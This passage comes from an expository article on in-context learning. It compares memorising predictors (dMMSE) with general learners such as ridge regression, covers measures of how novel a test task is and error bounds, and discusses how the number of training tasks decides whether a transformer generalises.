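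The test used cart-poles, simulated carts that balance a pole, with different gravity, masses and pole lengths. For each of 130 unseen cart-poles, it applied the true physics of every training cart-pole and compared the lowest resulting error with the network's error after more than 100 steps. The network's largest errors were close to this lowest error with four training cart-poles and fell below it with more.

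An error below the line is good evidence of learning but not proof, because an identifier can blend several stored tasks, and the blend may fit a new task better than any one of them. In the invented example, an equal mixture of slopes 0 and 3 would fit a slope of 1.5 exactly. As the context grows, though, the identifier usually puts nearly all the weight on a single stored task, so the test is more reliable after a long context than a short one.

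Raventós and colleagues use a related test that doesn't require searching for the nearest task. They take two seen regression vectors, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, and construct new tasks along a path between them. Each new task starts as a mixture $\mathbf{m} = s\,\mathbf{a} + (1-s)\,\mathbf{b}$, with $s$ between 0 and 1, which they then rescale:

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{new}} = \frac{\|\mathbf{a}\| + \|\mathbf{b}\|}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{m}}{\|\mathbf{m}\|}.$$

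The first factor gives every vector on the path the average length of the two ends. Without it, a simple average of the two vectors could be very short, making its targets so small that almost any prediction would have a low error. Averaged over many pairs, an identifier's error is low at both ends and rises towards the middle, while a network that has learned regression does about equally well all along the path.

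They also tested whether the transformer could be storing its training tasks imprecisely. They replaced each stored vector in the memorising formula with a cloud of nearby vectors, and chose the cloud width that gave the best results on new tasks. At intermediate numbers of training tasks, the transformer still did better on new tasks than this modified formula, so imprecise storage alone couldn't explain its success.

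### How new is an unseen task?

The generalisation axis depends on how different the test tasks are from the training tasks, and papers classify test tasks differently. Kirsch and colleagues count a new scrambling of the digits as an unseen task. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2025) uses much the same construction but counts a new scrambling as in-distribution, and only a change of dataset, such as from digits to clothing, as out-of-distribution. Generalising "out of distribution" in one paper can therefore be a harder test than generalising to "unseen tasks" in another.

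One remedy is to report results at several degrees of novelty. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) trains networks on regression vectors that all lie in a low-dimensional subspace. It then tests the networks on the training vectors, on new vectors from the same subspace, and on new vectors that can point in any direction. A network that has learned the subspace but not regression in general can pass the second test and fail the third.

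Novelty can also be a matter of degree. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) takes its training vectors from part of a sphere and tests networks at increasing angles away from it, up to 175 degrees. Some networks fail on new vectors from the training region, some succeed there but fail outside it, and some succeed in both. A test confined to the training region would not distinguish the last two groups.

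Angles are less useful when training tasks vary a lot in some directions and little in others. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* derives a measure for this case. Its authors explain the idea with a simpler version,

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(C_{\text{test}}\,C_{\text{train}}^{-1}\big),$$

where $d$ is the dimension and the two matrices describe how much the test and training tasks vary in each direction. If the training tasks had variance 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, test tasks that vary in the second direction count ten times as heavily as those that vary equally in the first. The full measure also allows for noise and for the limited number of training tasks. It predicted the error of transformers as well as that of the simplified model for which the authors derived it, so for regression at least, the novelty of a test can be calculated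 before anyone runs it.

### Ceilings, hard data and the length of the context

A network that starts at 80% can gain at most 20 points, while one that starts at 10% can gain 90. Dividing the gain by the room for improvement helps, unless there is no room. If the best possible score on a task is 95%, we can't tell whether a memoriser that starts at 95% could learn. It might contain a good learning procedure that it doesn't use on familiar tasks, and we could detect this only by testing it on unseen ones.

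Hard data can hide the differences between learners. On CIFAR10's colour photographs, the scores were close, with the transformer of Kirsch and colleagues at 19%, gradient descent at 15% and a recurrent network at 12%. On the ten random images, the transformer and gradient descent both got 100%, while the recurrent network got 59%. The random-image test is narrow, however, since a learner only has to match each image to its earlier appearance.

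The context can also be too short, because a general learner usually starts more slowly than an identifier. Wang and colleagues found that after about 10 steps, a network meta-trained on 8,000 widely varied cart-poles overtook one meta-trained on only four. A test that stopped at step 5 would have ranked them in the wrong order. The delay can be much longer. Gibson and colleagues calculated that, with 128 training chains, the ideal memorising predictor is close to its best after about 100 items, while the ideal generalising predictor performs comparably only after about 10,000. Neither predictor is a trained network, so poor training cannot explain the difference.

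Another reason to plot the whole curve is that the best prediction can come before the last. Wang and colleagues trained L2World on sequences of 2,000 images from 40,000 simulated homes. In new homes, its score rose from 21.57 decibels after 1 step to 24.92 after 1,000, then fell to 22.98 after 10,000, far beyond the length of its training sequences. Subtracting the first score from the last would give a gain of 1.4 decibels, less than half the gain at 1,000 steps. In the model of Lu and colleagues, the error can be lowest at an intermediate context length for some combinations of noise and task diversity.

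### Counting examples against an optimal learner

Slow improvement may mean that the network learns badly or that the task is hard. Comparing the network with an optimal learner, where one is known, can separate the two. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) presents a decomposition by Wakayama and Suzuki that splits the expected squared error of any in-context predictor into the error that even the best predictor would make with that many examples and the network's shortfall. For instance, an accuracy of 10% on the first scrambled digit of a new task involves no shortfall.

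Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, express the shortfall in examples. For a target error $r$, they find the smallest number of examples with which each learner reaches it, and divide:

$$\text{ratio}(r) = \frac{N_{\text{network}}(r)}{N_{\text{optimal}}(r)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the network learns as much from its examples as any learner could, and a ratio of 2 means it needs twice as many examples.

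Joo and Klabjan's tasks are curves that are sums of sine and cosine waves, with random weights and up to ten frequencies. The learner doesn't know how many frequencies a curve contains. The optimal learner fits a curve for every possible number of frequencies and averages the results, weighting each by how plausible that number is given the examples. Joo and Klabjan trained transformers on sequences of 50 examples, tested them on sequences of up to 100, and repeated this for nine combinations of signal and noise.

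For easy targets, which took about 19 examples on average, the transformers needed at most 10% more examples than the optimal learner. They needed about 20% more for harder targets and about 45% more for the hardest. The gap began to widen within the 50 examples that the transformers were trained to handle, so unfamiliar sequence lengths can't fully explain it.

A rough calculation from the paper shows how a slightly larger error can mean that a network needs many more examples. Suppose the optimal learner's avoidable error after $t$ examples is $C/\sqrt{t}$, and the network's is always larger by a fixed amount $\epsilon$. To reach an avoidable error of $q$, the optimal learner needs $C^2/q^2$ examples and the network needs $C^2/(q-\epsilon)^2$. The network therefore needs 1.23 times as many examples if $\epsilon$ is a tenth of $q$, and four times as many if it is half of $q$. If $\epsilon$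 equals $q$, no number of examples is enough. In all three cases, the two error curves might look close together on a graph.

Joo and Klabjan conclude that this inefficiency is inherent in in-context learning, but their proof assumes that the network's shortfall never drops below some positive level. Their experiments support the assumption for transformers, since larger models and longer training sequences reduced the shortfall but didn't eliminate it. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) reports a different result for a selective state-space model, a type of recurrent network in which the input controls what the state keeps. Its shortfall fell to nearly zero as the number of training tasks grew, while that of a simplified transformer levelled off. The experiment didn't vary the length of the context, so it doesn't settle what happens after very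 many examples, but it suggests that the minimum shortfall may be specific to particular architectures.

Joo and Klabjan's ratio measures only the learning axis, because every test curve comes from the same distribution as the training curves. Using such a ratio on both axes requires deciding what the optimal learner should know. On seen tasks, the best predictor knows the list of training tasks, so even a perfect general learner would need more examples than this predictor, roughly a hundred times as many in the Markov chains of Gibson and colleagues. On unseen tasks, the list doesn't help, so the fair comparison is with a predictor that knows only the wider distribution.

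Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, also use examples as their unit, but to measure the value of a hint. Their tasks are linear regressions in five dimensions, and the hint is a vector close to the true one. The hint's effective sample size is the number of extra examples the same network would need to reach the same error without it. For a precise and reliable hint given before any examples, the optimal value was 16.1, and their transformers achieved 14.3.

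They also changed the conditions between training and testing, which brings in the generalisation axis. Some transformers were trained with hints that were irrelevant one time in ten. When every hint in the test was relevant, these networks still discounted them and got only 60% of the optimal value. They had no examples to check a hint against, so they could not detect that the hints had become more reliable.

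Nguyen and colleagues warn that a large effective sample size does not necessarily mean a small error, because it is measured relative to the same network's performance without the hint. A network that learns slowly from examples can need many more of them to match the improvement from even a modest hint.

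## Why can a network learn well on familiar tasks and still fail on new ones?

Meta-training counts errors only on the training tasks, so the procedure that makes the fewest errors there may be useless on other tasks. A network that comes close to this procedure will appear to learn very well until it is tested on a new task. Linear regression shows this exactly, because formulas are known for both the best predictor on a fixed list of tasks and the best predictor on all tasks of the same kind.

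### Two optimal predictors

Take the regression problem of Raventós and colleagues again, with task vectors $\mathbf{w}$ of $D$ numbers and noise variance $\sigma^2$. A predictor makes its $k$-th prediction from $k-1$ examples and a new input $\mathbf{x}_k$. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is $\hat{\mathbf{w}}_k^\top\mathbf{x}_k$, where $\hat{\mathbf{w}}_k$ is an average over all possible tasks:

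$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_k = \frac{\int \mathbf{w}\; p(\mathbf{w}) \prod_{j=1}^{k-1} p(y_j \mid \mathbf{x}_j, \mathbf{w})\, d\mathbf{w}}{\int p(\mathbf{w}) \prod_{j=1}^{k-1} p(y_j \mid \mathbf{x}_j, \mathbf{w})\, d\mathbf{w}}.$$

The prior, $p(\mathbf{w})$, is the probability of each task before any examples arrive. The product is the likelihood, which measures how well the task fits the targets so far. The denominator makes the weights add up to 1.

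Suppose the training tasks are $M$ vectors $\mathbf{w}^{(1)}, \dots, \mathbf{w}^{(M)}$, all equally common. The prior is then $1/M$ for each of these and zero for every other vector, and the average becomes

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_k^{\text{dMMSE}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\big(y_j - \mathbf{w}^{(i)\top}\mathbf{x}_j\big)^2\Big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\big(y_j - \mathbf{w}^{(l)\top}\mathbf{x}_j\big)^2\Big)}\;\mathbf{w}^{(i)}.$$

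This is the memorising predictor from earlier sections, dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error), with the denominator written out. Dividing by $2\sigma^2$ makes a stored vector's errors count for less when the data are noisy.

Now suppose instead that any vector can be a task, with each component drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The same average becomes ridge regression:

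$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_k^{\text{ridge}} = \big(\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X} + \sigma^2\mathbf{I}\big)^{-1}\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{y}.$$

$\mathbf{X}$ is a table with one row for each of the $k-1$ example inputs, $\mathbf{y}$ is the list of their targets, and $\mathbf{I}$ is the $D \times D$ identity matrix. Without the term $\sigma^2\mathbf{I}$, this would be ordinary least squares. The term shrinks the estimate towards zero. The estimate is zero when there are no examples, and the term has less effect as the number of examples grows.

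The ridge formula contains no training task, only the noise level and (through the choice of variance 1) the general spread of tasks. But a network that fully minimised its loss on $M$ tasks would compute dMMSE. (In practice, transformers depart from dMMSE once the number of training tasks is large enough.)

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose $D = 1$, so that a task is a slope. The training slopes are +1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.25 and every input is 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, the outputs happen to contain no noise, although both predictors allow for it.

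If the true slope is 1, the first example has target 1. The stored slope +1 fits it exactly, while −1 misses by 2, a squared error of 4. The weight of −1 relative to +1 is therefore $\exp(-4/0.5) = \exp(-8)$, or about 0.0003, and dMMSE estimates the slope as 0.999. The ridge estimate after $n$ examples is the true slope times $n/(n+0.25)$, which is 0.8 after one example.

| Examples | Slope 1 (seen): dMMSE | Slope 1 (seen): ridge | Slope 2 (unseen): dMMSE | Slope 2 (unseen): ridge |
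| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.88 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.97 |

On the seen slope, ridge would need 373 examples to get as close as dMMSE gets with one. dMMSE needs fewer examples because it only chooses between two options, while ridge has to estimate a number that could be anything.

On the unseen slope of 2, the first example counts against −1 even more strongly, and dMMSE settles on an estimate of 1. A longer context can't raise the estimate further, because no weighted average of +1 and −1 is larger than 1. The remaining error of 1 is the distance to the closest stored slope, so it is a best-matching error.

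More examples can make an identifier worse. If the true slope is 0.1, both predictors start with an estimate of 0, which is nearly right. The examples fit a slope of +1 slightly better than −1, and this advantage accumulates, so dMMSE estimates 0.38 after one example, 0.92 after four and almost exactly 1 after sixteen. A network whose predictions on new tasks get worse as the context grows may therefore be using the context as it was trained to.

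The floor exists because dMMSE gives every slope except +1 and −1 a prior probability of zero. Each example updates a slope's probability by multiplying it, so the other slopes stay at zero no matter how many examples there are.

### How many stored tasks would be enough?

Storing more tasks lowers the minimum error dMMSE can reach on new ones. With slopes stored at every tenth between −3 and 3, dMMSE would end up within 0.05 of almost any slope drawn from the distribution that ridge assumes. In higher dimensions, the same coverage requires far more stored tasks. Raventós and colleagues computed both predictors with about a million stored vectors and found that dMMSE's predictions on new tasks differed more from ridge's as the dimension rose.

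In *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026) relate prediction accuracy to the number of "anchor functions" needed to cover a family of functions that need not be linear. They choose the anchors so that every task in the family is within a distance $r$ of at least one. The examples then determine a weight for each anchor, much as in dMMSE, and the prediction is the weighted average. They prove that with ideal weights the root-mean-square error is at most $3r$ on any task in the family, including tasks that are not anchors. They assume that as $r$ shrinks, the number of anchors needed grows no faster than $r^{-d_f}$, where $d_f$ is the family's intrinsic dimension (roughly, the number of independent ways its tasks can vary). At that rate, halving $r$ takes 4 times as many anchors if $d_f$ is 2, and about two million times as many if it is 21.

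So identification can work on new tasks if the family is narrow enough to cover. Shi and colleagues demonstrated the benefit of a narrow family using quadratic functions of five variables, which have 21 coefficients. They trained one transformer on the whole family and another on a hidden two-dimensional part of it, then tested both on functions from that part. For comparison, they fitted ridge regression with all 21 terms to each set of examples.

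| Examples | Trained on the hidden part | Trained on the whole family | Ridge regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.078 | 0.667 | 0.677 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.500 | 0.478 |
| 16 | 0.017 | 0.355 | 0.165 |
| 20 | 0.016 | 0.267 | 0.038 |

The numbers are mean squared errors. With four examples, the specialised transformer was about as accurate as ridge regression with between 16 and 20. It may have stored something like anchors or learned to do regression within the two dimensions, but the experiment doesn't show which. The specialised transformer also wasn't tested on quadratics outside the hidden part, where neither method would be expected to work.

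### Bounds for recognising and learning an environment

The same floor appears in the bounds of Wang and colleagues for world models. They compare environment recognition with environment learning, which builds its predictions from the context alone, by counting how often each observation followed each situation. Total variation (TV), their measure of error, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For a new environment $e_0$ and a context of $T$ steps, the bounds are

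$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat{p}_{\text{recognition}}, p_{e_0}) \le \min\left[\frac{\alpha\,(|\mathcal{E}|-1)}{3\sqrt{T}},\; \max_{e_1,e_2\in\mathcal{E}}\mathrm{TV}(p_{e_1},p_{e_2})\right] + \min_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\mathrm{TV}(\hat{p}_{\theta,e},p_{e_0}),$$

$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat{p}_{\text{learning}}, p_{e_0}) \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,|O|\,|S|\,|A|\,\log(4|O|/\delta)}{T}}.$$

In the recognition bound, $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of training environments and $\hat{p}_{\theta,e}$ is the network's stored model of environment $e$. The factor $\alpha$ is large when two environments are almost identical but differ sharply in a few situations, because the context may not include those situations. The term in square brackets is the penalty for picking the wrong stored environment. It can't exceed the largest difference between two training environments, so mistaking one environment for a nearly identical one does little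 harm. In the learning bound, $|O|$, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of possible observations, states and actions, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails.

Both bounds contain a term that halves when the context becomes four times as long, but the bound for recognition also includes the error of the best-matching stored model, which a longer context does not reduce. In the training environments, this error is close to zero if the stored models are accurate, so it does not show up in the training loss.

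The proofs make strong assumptions. There are finitely many states, observations and actions, and both methods infer the current state perfectly. The context samples every combination of state and action equally often, which an agent walking through a maze wouldn't do. The learning bound also requires

$$T > 4|S|^2|A|^2\log(4|S||A|/\delta).$$

For an environment with just ten fully visible states and two actions, with $\delta = 0.05$, this means about 11,800 steps, and even then the bound allows an error of 0.48. The bounds are therefore a better guide to how errors shrink than to how large they are.

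### What the bounds can't prove

Wang and colleagues use the two bounds to predict which method training will favour. The number of environments appears only in the recognition bound and their complexity only in the learning bound, so they conclude that many simple environments favour learning. They acknowledge that the actual errors are intractable and that they are comparing upper limits, but the method with the lower limit may still have the larger error.

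The recognition bound is very loose for environments that are easy to tell apart. Earlier in the proof, the probability of mistaking one environment for another falls as $\exp(-T\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ measures how much evidence an average step provides. The slower $1/\sqrt{T}$ appears only because Wang and colleagues then take the worst possible $\Delta$ for each $T$. If $\Delta$ is 0.1 and $T$ is 100, one rival environment contributes an error of about 0.00001 by the earlier expression and 0.033 by the final bound (with $\alpha = 1$). With a fixed set of distinct environments, recognition should therefore be much faster than learning, as in the example with two slopes, even though the bounds for both have a $1/\sqrt{T}$ term.

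The proof also assumes that the stored environment that best explains the data is the closest one in total variation, which isn't always true. Suppose a robot's wheel slips 1% of the time in a new environment, never in one stored environment, and 10% of the time in another. The stored environments are 0.01 and 0.09 away from the new one, but the first slip rules out the closer one, so recognition selects the more distant one. Recognition's error floor can therefore be higher than the best-matching error.

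None of this removes the floor, which exists because there are only stored models to choose from. The bounds don't determine which method a given network will adopt, so Wang and colleagues had to investigate that with their cart-pole and maze experiments.

### Too little context or too few tasks

A network can do badly on a new task because the context contains too little information, or because its training didn't produce a good procedure for using that information. The decomposition by Wakayama and Suzuki from the previous section separates the two. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), they write the risk $R$ (the average squared error beyond unavoidable noise) of a predictor $M$ as

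$$R(M) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\mathbb{E}\big[(M(P^k) - M_{\text{Bayes}}(P^k))^2\big]}_{\text{Bayes gap}} + \underbrace{R_{\text{PV}}}_{\text{posterior variance}}.$$

$P^k$ is the $k$-th input, made up of the context so far and a query, $p$ is the number of predictions, and $M_{\text{Bayes}}$ is the best possible predictor for the distribution of tasks. Even this predictor makes some error, called the posterior variance, which only a longer context reduces. Better training or a better architecture can reduce the Bayes gap.

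In the one-dimensional example, suppose the true slope comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior variance after $n$ examples is $0.25/(n+0.25)$, which is 0.2 after one example, 0.059 after four and 0.015 after sixteen. Ridge's error equals this variance, so it has no Bayes gap. The average squared error of dMMSE levels off at about 0.40, and almost all of that is eventually Bayes gap because the posterior variance shrinks to zero. But when the slope is drawn only from +1 and −1, dMMSE is the best possible predictor and has no Bayes gap. A network can therefore be optimal on its training tasks and still have a large Bayes gap on a wider range of tasks.

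How does the number of training tasks affect the gap? Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer-Based In-Context Score Operator Learning for Diffusion Models*, prove a bound for diffusion models, which generate images or other data by gradually removing noise. A task here is a probability distribution, such as fluid flows at one viscosity. The context contains $n$ samples from it, and the network has to generate more. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of pixels, the expected excess error is at most

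$$n^{-\frac{2}{d+6}} + n^{\frac{1}{2}+\frac{4}{d+6}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{KJ}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{KJN_T}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension of the data, $K$ is the number of training tasks, $J$ is the number of contexts drawn from each task and $N_T$ is the number of noisy versions of each query. Collecting more data from the same tasks increases $J$ or $N_T$, but has no effect on the $1/\sqrt{K}$ term. Only new tasks reduce it.

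The factor in front of the brackets grows with the context length. If $d$ is 2, it is simply $n$, so doubling the context requires four times as many training tasks to keep the $1/\sqrt{K}$ contribution the same. A longer context gives the network more information about each task, but also more possible procedures for training to choose between. (This is again an upper bound, and the true cost may grow more slowly.)

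The network can represent a general solution. Xu and colleagues construct a transformer that averages the context samples, giving more weight to those closer to the query, and its weights contain no information about any particular task. The task terms arise because training may instead produce different weights that do equally well on the $K$ training tasks. *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* (2026) makes the same point about regression, with a bound that has separate terms for the limited context, the network's imperfect implementation of the procedure, the finite number of training tasks, and training that stops short of the minimum. More training tasks help to select a good procedure, but the network's only information about a new function is still the $n$ examples in its context.

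*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes the context length in training, $N$, from the number of examples available at test time, $k$, which may be smaller. Its bound includes $N$, $k$ and the number of tasks. A network trained on very long sequences can still be given too few examples of a new task at test time.

These three bounds apply only to new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. Xu and colleagues also tested some tasks outside that distribution, after training on fluid flows from two ranges of viscosity. One measure of error, based on the energy in the flow at different scales, averaged 0.129 within those ranges, 0.117 just below them, 0.098 in the gap between them and 0.230 above them. Each outside result comes from a single viscosity, but the pattern suggests that error doesn't always increase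 outside the training ranges.

### The price of storing tasks

Shi and colleagues also derive a bound with separate context and task terms, for the method based on anchor functions. It is roughly the larger of

$$n^{-1/3} \quad\text{and}\quad \left(\frac{n^2}{\Gamma}\right)^{\frac{2}{q+2}}, \qquad q = d_f + \frac{3d_x}{\alpha}.$$

$\Gamma$ is the number of training tasks, each seen once, and $d_x$ is the dimension of the inputs. The smoothness $\alpha$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ of Wang and colleagues) is 1 if the functions have limited steepness and less than 1 if they can be rougher.

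They compare this with a bound by Ching and colleagues for a transformer that carries out local regression, which estimates the answer to a query from nearby examples. This is a general rule and needs no stored functions. Its context term is $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d_x)}$ and its task term is $1/\Gamma$. Suppose the inputs have ten dimensions, the family of tasks has two and $\alpha$ is 1:

| | Stored anchor functions | Local regression |
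| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples needed to halve the context term | 8 times as many | 64 times as many |
| Training tasks needed to halve the task term | about 131,000 times as many | twice as many |

A network that stores functions does most of its learning during meta-training. A network that uses local regression has to learn about the ten-dimensional input space again for every new task, so it needs many more examples per task, but training can find the local regression rule with far fewer tasks. A network that learns quickly on a familiar family of tasks may owe that speed to knowledge that doesn't apply to other families.

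The exact figures are only roughly comparable, because they come from upper bounds with different assumptions. For example, Shi and colleagues assume targets without noise, while Ching and colleagues allow noise. The comparison also reverses when inputs have fewer than four dimensions and $\alpha = 1$, because the context term for local regression then shrinks faster than $n^{-1/3}$. It would be odd if choosing among stored functions were really slower than learning from scratch, so the exponent $1/3$ probably reflects the method of proof.

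### When the test tasks vary in different directions

So far, new tasks have mostly come from the same distribution as the training tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* allows the two distributions to differ. The measure of novelty in the previous section comes from its formula for the error of a simplified attention layer trained on linear regression. With the same matrices $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$, and a large dimension $d$, the error is approximately

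$$e_{\text{scalar}} + \frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(C_{\text{test}}\,\mathcal{K}\big).$$

The first part depends on how much the test tasks vary overall but not on the directions in which they vary. The matrix $\mathcal{K}$ depends on $C_{\text{train}}$, the number of training tasks and sequences, the context length and the noise. Like $C_{\text{train}}^{-1}$ in the simpler version of the measure, it is largest in the directions where the training tasks vary least. The proof of this ordering requires more than $d^2$ training sequences, but the ordering is conjectured to hold with fewer.

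Ridge regression shows more simply why this happens. If the training tasks have variance $v$ in some direction, the best estimate in that direction recovers a fraction $n/(n + \sigma^2/v)$ of the true value after $n$ examples (again with noise-free outputs and inputs of size 1). With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and $v = 1$, four examples recover 94%. With $v = 0.1$, four recover only 62% and sixteen recover 86%, so learning is slower in directions that were rare in training. With $v = 0$, no number of examples recovers anything, so error remains in directions that never occurred in training, as with dMMSE.

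In the attention model, adding training tasks can increase the test error when the test tasks vary mainly in directions that were weak in training. Presumably the network learns more accurately from the extra tasks which directions it can neglect in training, and those are the directions that matter in the test.

Training on the test distribution isn't always best. In one comparison, the variance fell gradually from the strongest direction to the weakest. With few training tasks, the error was lower if training concentrated more heavily on the strong directions than the test did. A small set of tasks isn't enough to learn every direction well, so it can be better to learn a few properly. Too much concentration raised the error, and the advantage faded as the number of tasks grew.

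A network can do better on a new task distribution than on the one it was trained on, without being a general learner. If the training tasks and the total variance of the test tasks are fixed, error is lowest when the test tasks vary only in the direction in which the training tasks vary most.

These results come from an exact solution of a very simple model. In tests on a two-layer transformer, the measure's rank correlation with the error was 0.99, compared with 0.96 for the simpler $\mathrm{tr}(C_{\text{test}}C_{\text{train}}^{-1})$ and 0.39 for a standard measure of similarity between matrices.

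### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar inputs

A network can also fail when the distribution of tasks stays the same and only the inputs change. In *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a case where each input is one of $K$ fixed orthogonal vectors. A task assigns a random number to each vector. The context lists inputs with their numbers, and the network has to give the number for a query vector. A single attention layer only needs to find the same vector in the context and copy its number.

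After training, the layer gives a high score to a context item that matches the query and low scores to the others, but it has learned these scores only for the training vectors. If the test vectors are all at right angles to the training vectors, every score is zero, whether or not the item matches. The layer then attends equally to every item and outputs the average of the numbers in the context. Its expected squared error is $(K-1)/K$ of the error from always answering zero, so with ten vectors, using the context removes only a tenth of that error. Looking up a matching item is a general rule, but the network can apply it only to inputs that its scores can distinguish.

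Overlap between the directions of the training and test vectors helps but doesn't guarantee success. Suppose the test vectors span the same space as the training vectors, and one test vector points in the average direction of all the training vectors. Training raises the score for matching vectors and lowers it for different ones, and these effects cancel in the average direction. Queries with that vector therefore get no useful attention.

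*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* describes a more general result by Wakayama and Suzuki. When the inputs change between training and testing, the posterior variance depends only on the new setting, and the penalty for the change appears entirely in the Bayes gap. The penalty is proportional to the Wasserstein distance between the input distributions, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. The example of the average direction shows that distance alone can't predict the error on every query. Kirsch and colleagues changed both the inputs and the tasks when they replaced digits with photographs, so either mismatch could explain a low score.

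## What in training decides which kind of algorithm a network ends up with?

In linear regression, a network that fully minimised its loss on a fixed list of tasks would become an identifier, but many trained networks become general learners instead. Most experiments on why this happens have varied the number of training tasks.

### From memorising to learning

As Kirsch and colleagues increased the number of scrambled-image training tasks, their transformers moved from task memorisation to task identification and then to general learning. The phases came in the same order for several sets of training images.

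The last phase required at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network. The number of tasks needed depends on the set-up. Some runs of a smaller transformer, with internal vectors of 64 entries instead of 256, generalised at about 6,000 tasks. A network in another configuration was still memorising at 16,384 tasks and generalised at 65,536.

Near 6,000 tasks, the runs split into the two groups described earlier, even when they differed only in their random seed. In the memorising group, the final training loss rose with the number of tasks, because more tasks are harder to store in a network of fixed size. At about that point, some runs reached a lower training loss by learning each task from its context, and with more tasks all of them did. So in this experiment, general learning was also the better way to do well on the training tasks. Near 6,000 tasks, chance seems to have determined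 which runs learned this way.

### The threshold in linear regression

Raventós and colleagues studied a problem in which general learning is not the best strategy for the training tasks. Their regression vectors had 8 dimensions, each sequence had up to 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.25. Their main network, an eight-layer transformer, trained on 256 sequences at each of 500,000 steps, or 128 million sequences in all.

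The change from identifier to general learner was gradual. Above about 64 tasks, the network's predictions began to differ from those of dMMSE, the best predictor for the training list. At 1,024 tasks, the network beat dMMSE on new vectors halfway between two from the training list, but was still worse than ridge regression, the best predictor for all vectors. At $2^{15}$ tasks, it matched ridge regression on these halfway vectors.

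To find a sharper boundary, Raventós and colleagues kept the list of tasks fixed and gave the network more data, with 512 or 1,024 sequences per step. With up to $2^{14}$ (16,384) tasks, the extra data made the network more specialised, moving its predictions towards dMMSE or away from ridge. From $2^{15}$ (32,768) tasks upwards, the extra data moved its predictions closer to ridge, on seen and new tasks alike, even though the network was getting more practice on the same tasks. The threshold was in the same place when they doubled the number of steps instead of the number of sequences per step.

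The same change can have opposite effects because each training sequence contains information about its own task, which helps a network that stores tasks, and is also another example of linear regression, which helps a network carry out a rule that works for any vector. Below the threshold, extra sequences help the network lower its loss by storing the vectors more exactly. Above it, the network seems to have settled on the general rule, so extra sequences mainly help it apply that rule more accurately. Even with 32,768 tasks, each one appeared in about 3,900 sequences, so the tasks were not too rare to store.

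For anyone collecting training data, this means that more data from too few tasks can make a network worse on new ones.

### Is the threshold only a matter of time?

Raventós and colleagues tested whether longer training would also turn a network above the threshold into an identifier. They used a smaller transformer with four layers, whose threshold stayed between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks even when it trained on up to eight times as much data. With few tasks, its predictions first approached ridge and then moved towards dMMSE. The step at which they came closest to ridge grew roughly as $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks about doubled the delay. With more than 1,024 tasks, the predictions were still approaching ridge when training ended, though this trend implied that they should have turned back by then.

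They also averaged the weights of two networks, one trained on a finite list of tasks and one trained on a new task in every sequence. If two networks have learned similar solutions, their average should work about as well as either one. It did when the list had about $2^{13}$ tasks or more. With shorter lists, the average was much worse than both networks. This suggests that a network trained on enough tasks learns much the same solution as one that never sees a task twice.

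Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the conclusion and report that networks keep moving closer to the memorising solution even above the threshold. Both observations could be correct, because as a network makes fewer mistakes of every kind, its predictions can approach both formulas at once. This is particularly true on seen tasks, where the formulas nearly agree if the list is long. A falling distance to ridge therefore doesn't rule out a slow drift towards dMMSE.

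Gibson and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two views. In their Markov-chain experiments, they find two thresholds in the number of tasks. Above the first, the network learns the general solution before it can memorise, because more tasks slow memorisation but hardly affect general learning. Memorisation can still replace the general solution with further training. The second threshold probably reflects the network's limited capacity to store and retrieve tasks, and above it longer training shouldn't bring memorisation back. The threshold in the small regression network looks more like the second kind, since eight times as much data didn't move it, but nobody has shown that the same limit causes it.

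### Dimension, weight decay and size

Raventós and colleagues found that the threshold grew in proportion to the dimension, from roughly $2^{14}$ tasks with 8 dimensions to $2^{15}$ with 16 and $2^{16}$ with 32. They lengthened the context and adjusted the noise to match the dimension. At about a million tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge in every dimension tested, while dMMSE fell further behind ridge as the dimension rose.

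This result also counts against the simplest capacity explanation, that the threshold is the point where the network runs out of room. The experiments used the same network for all three dimensions, and a vector with 32 entries takes more room to store than one with 8. Under that explanation, the threshold should have fallen as the dimension rose.

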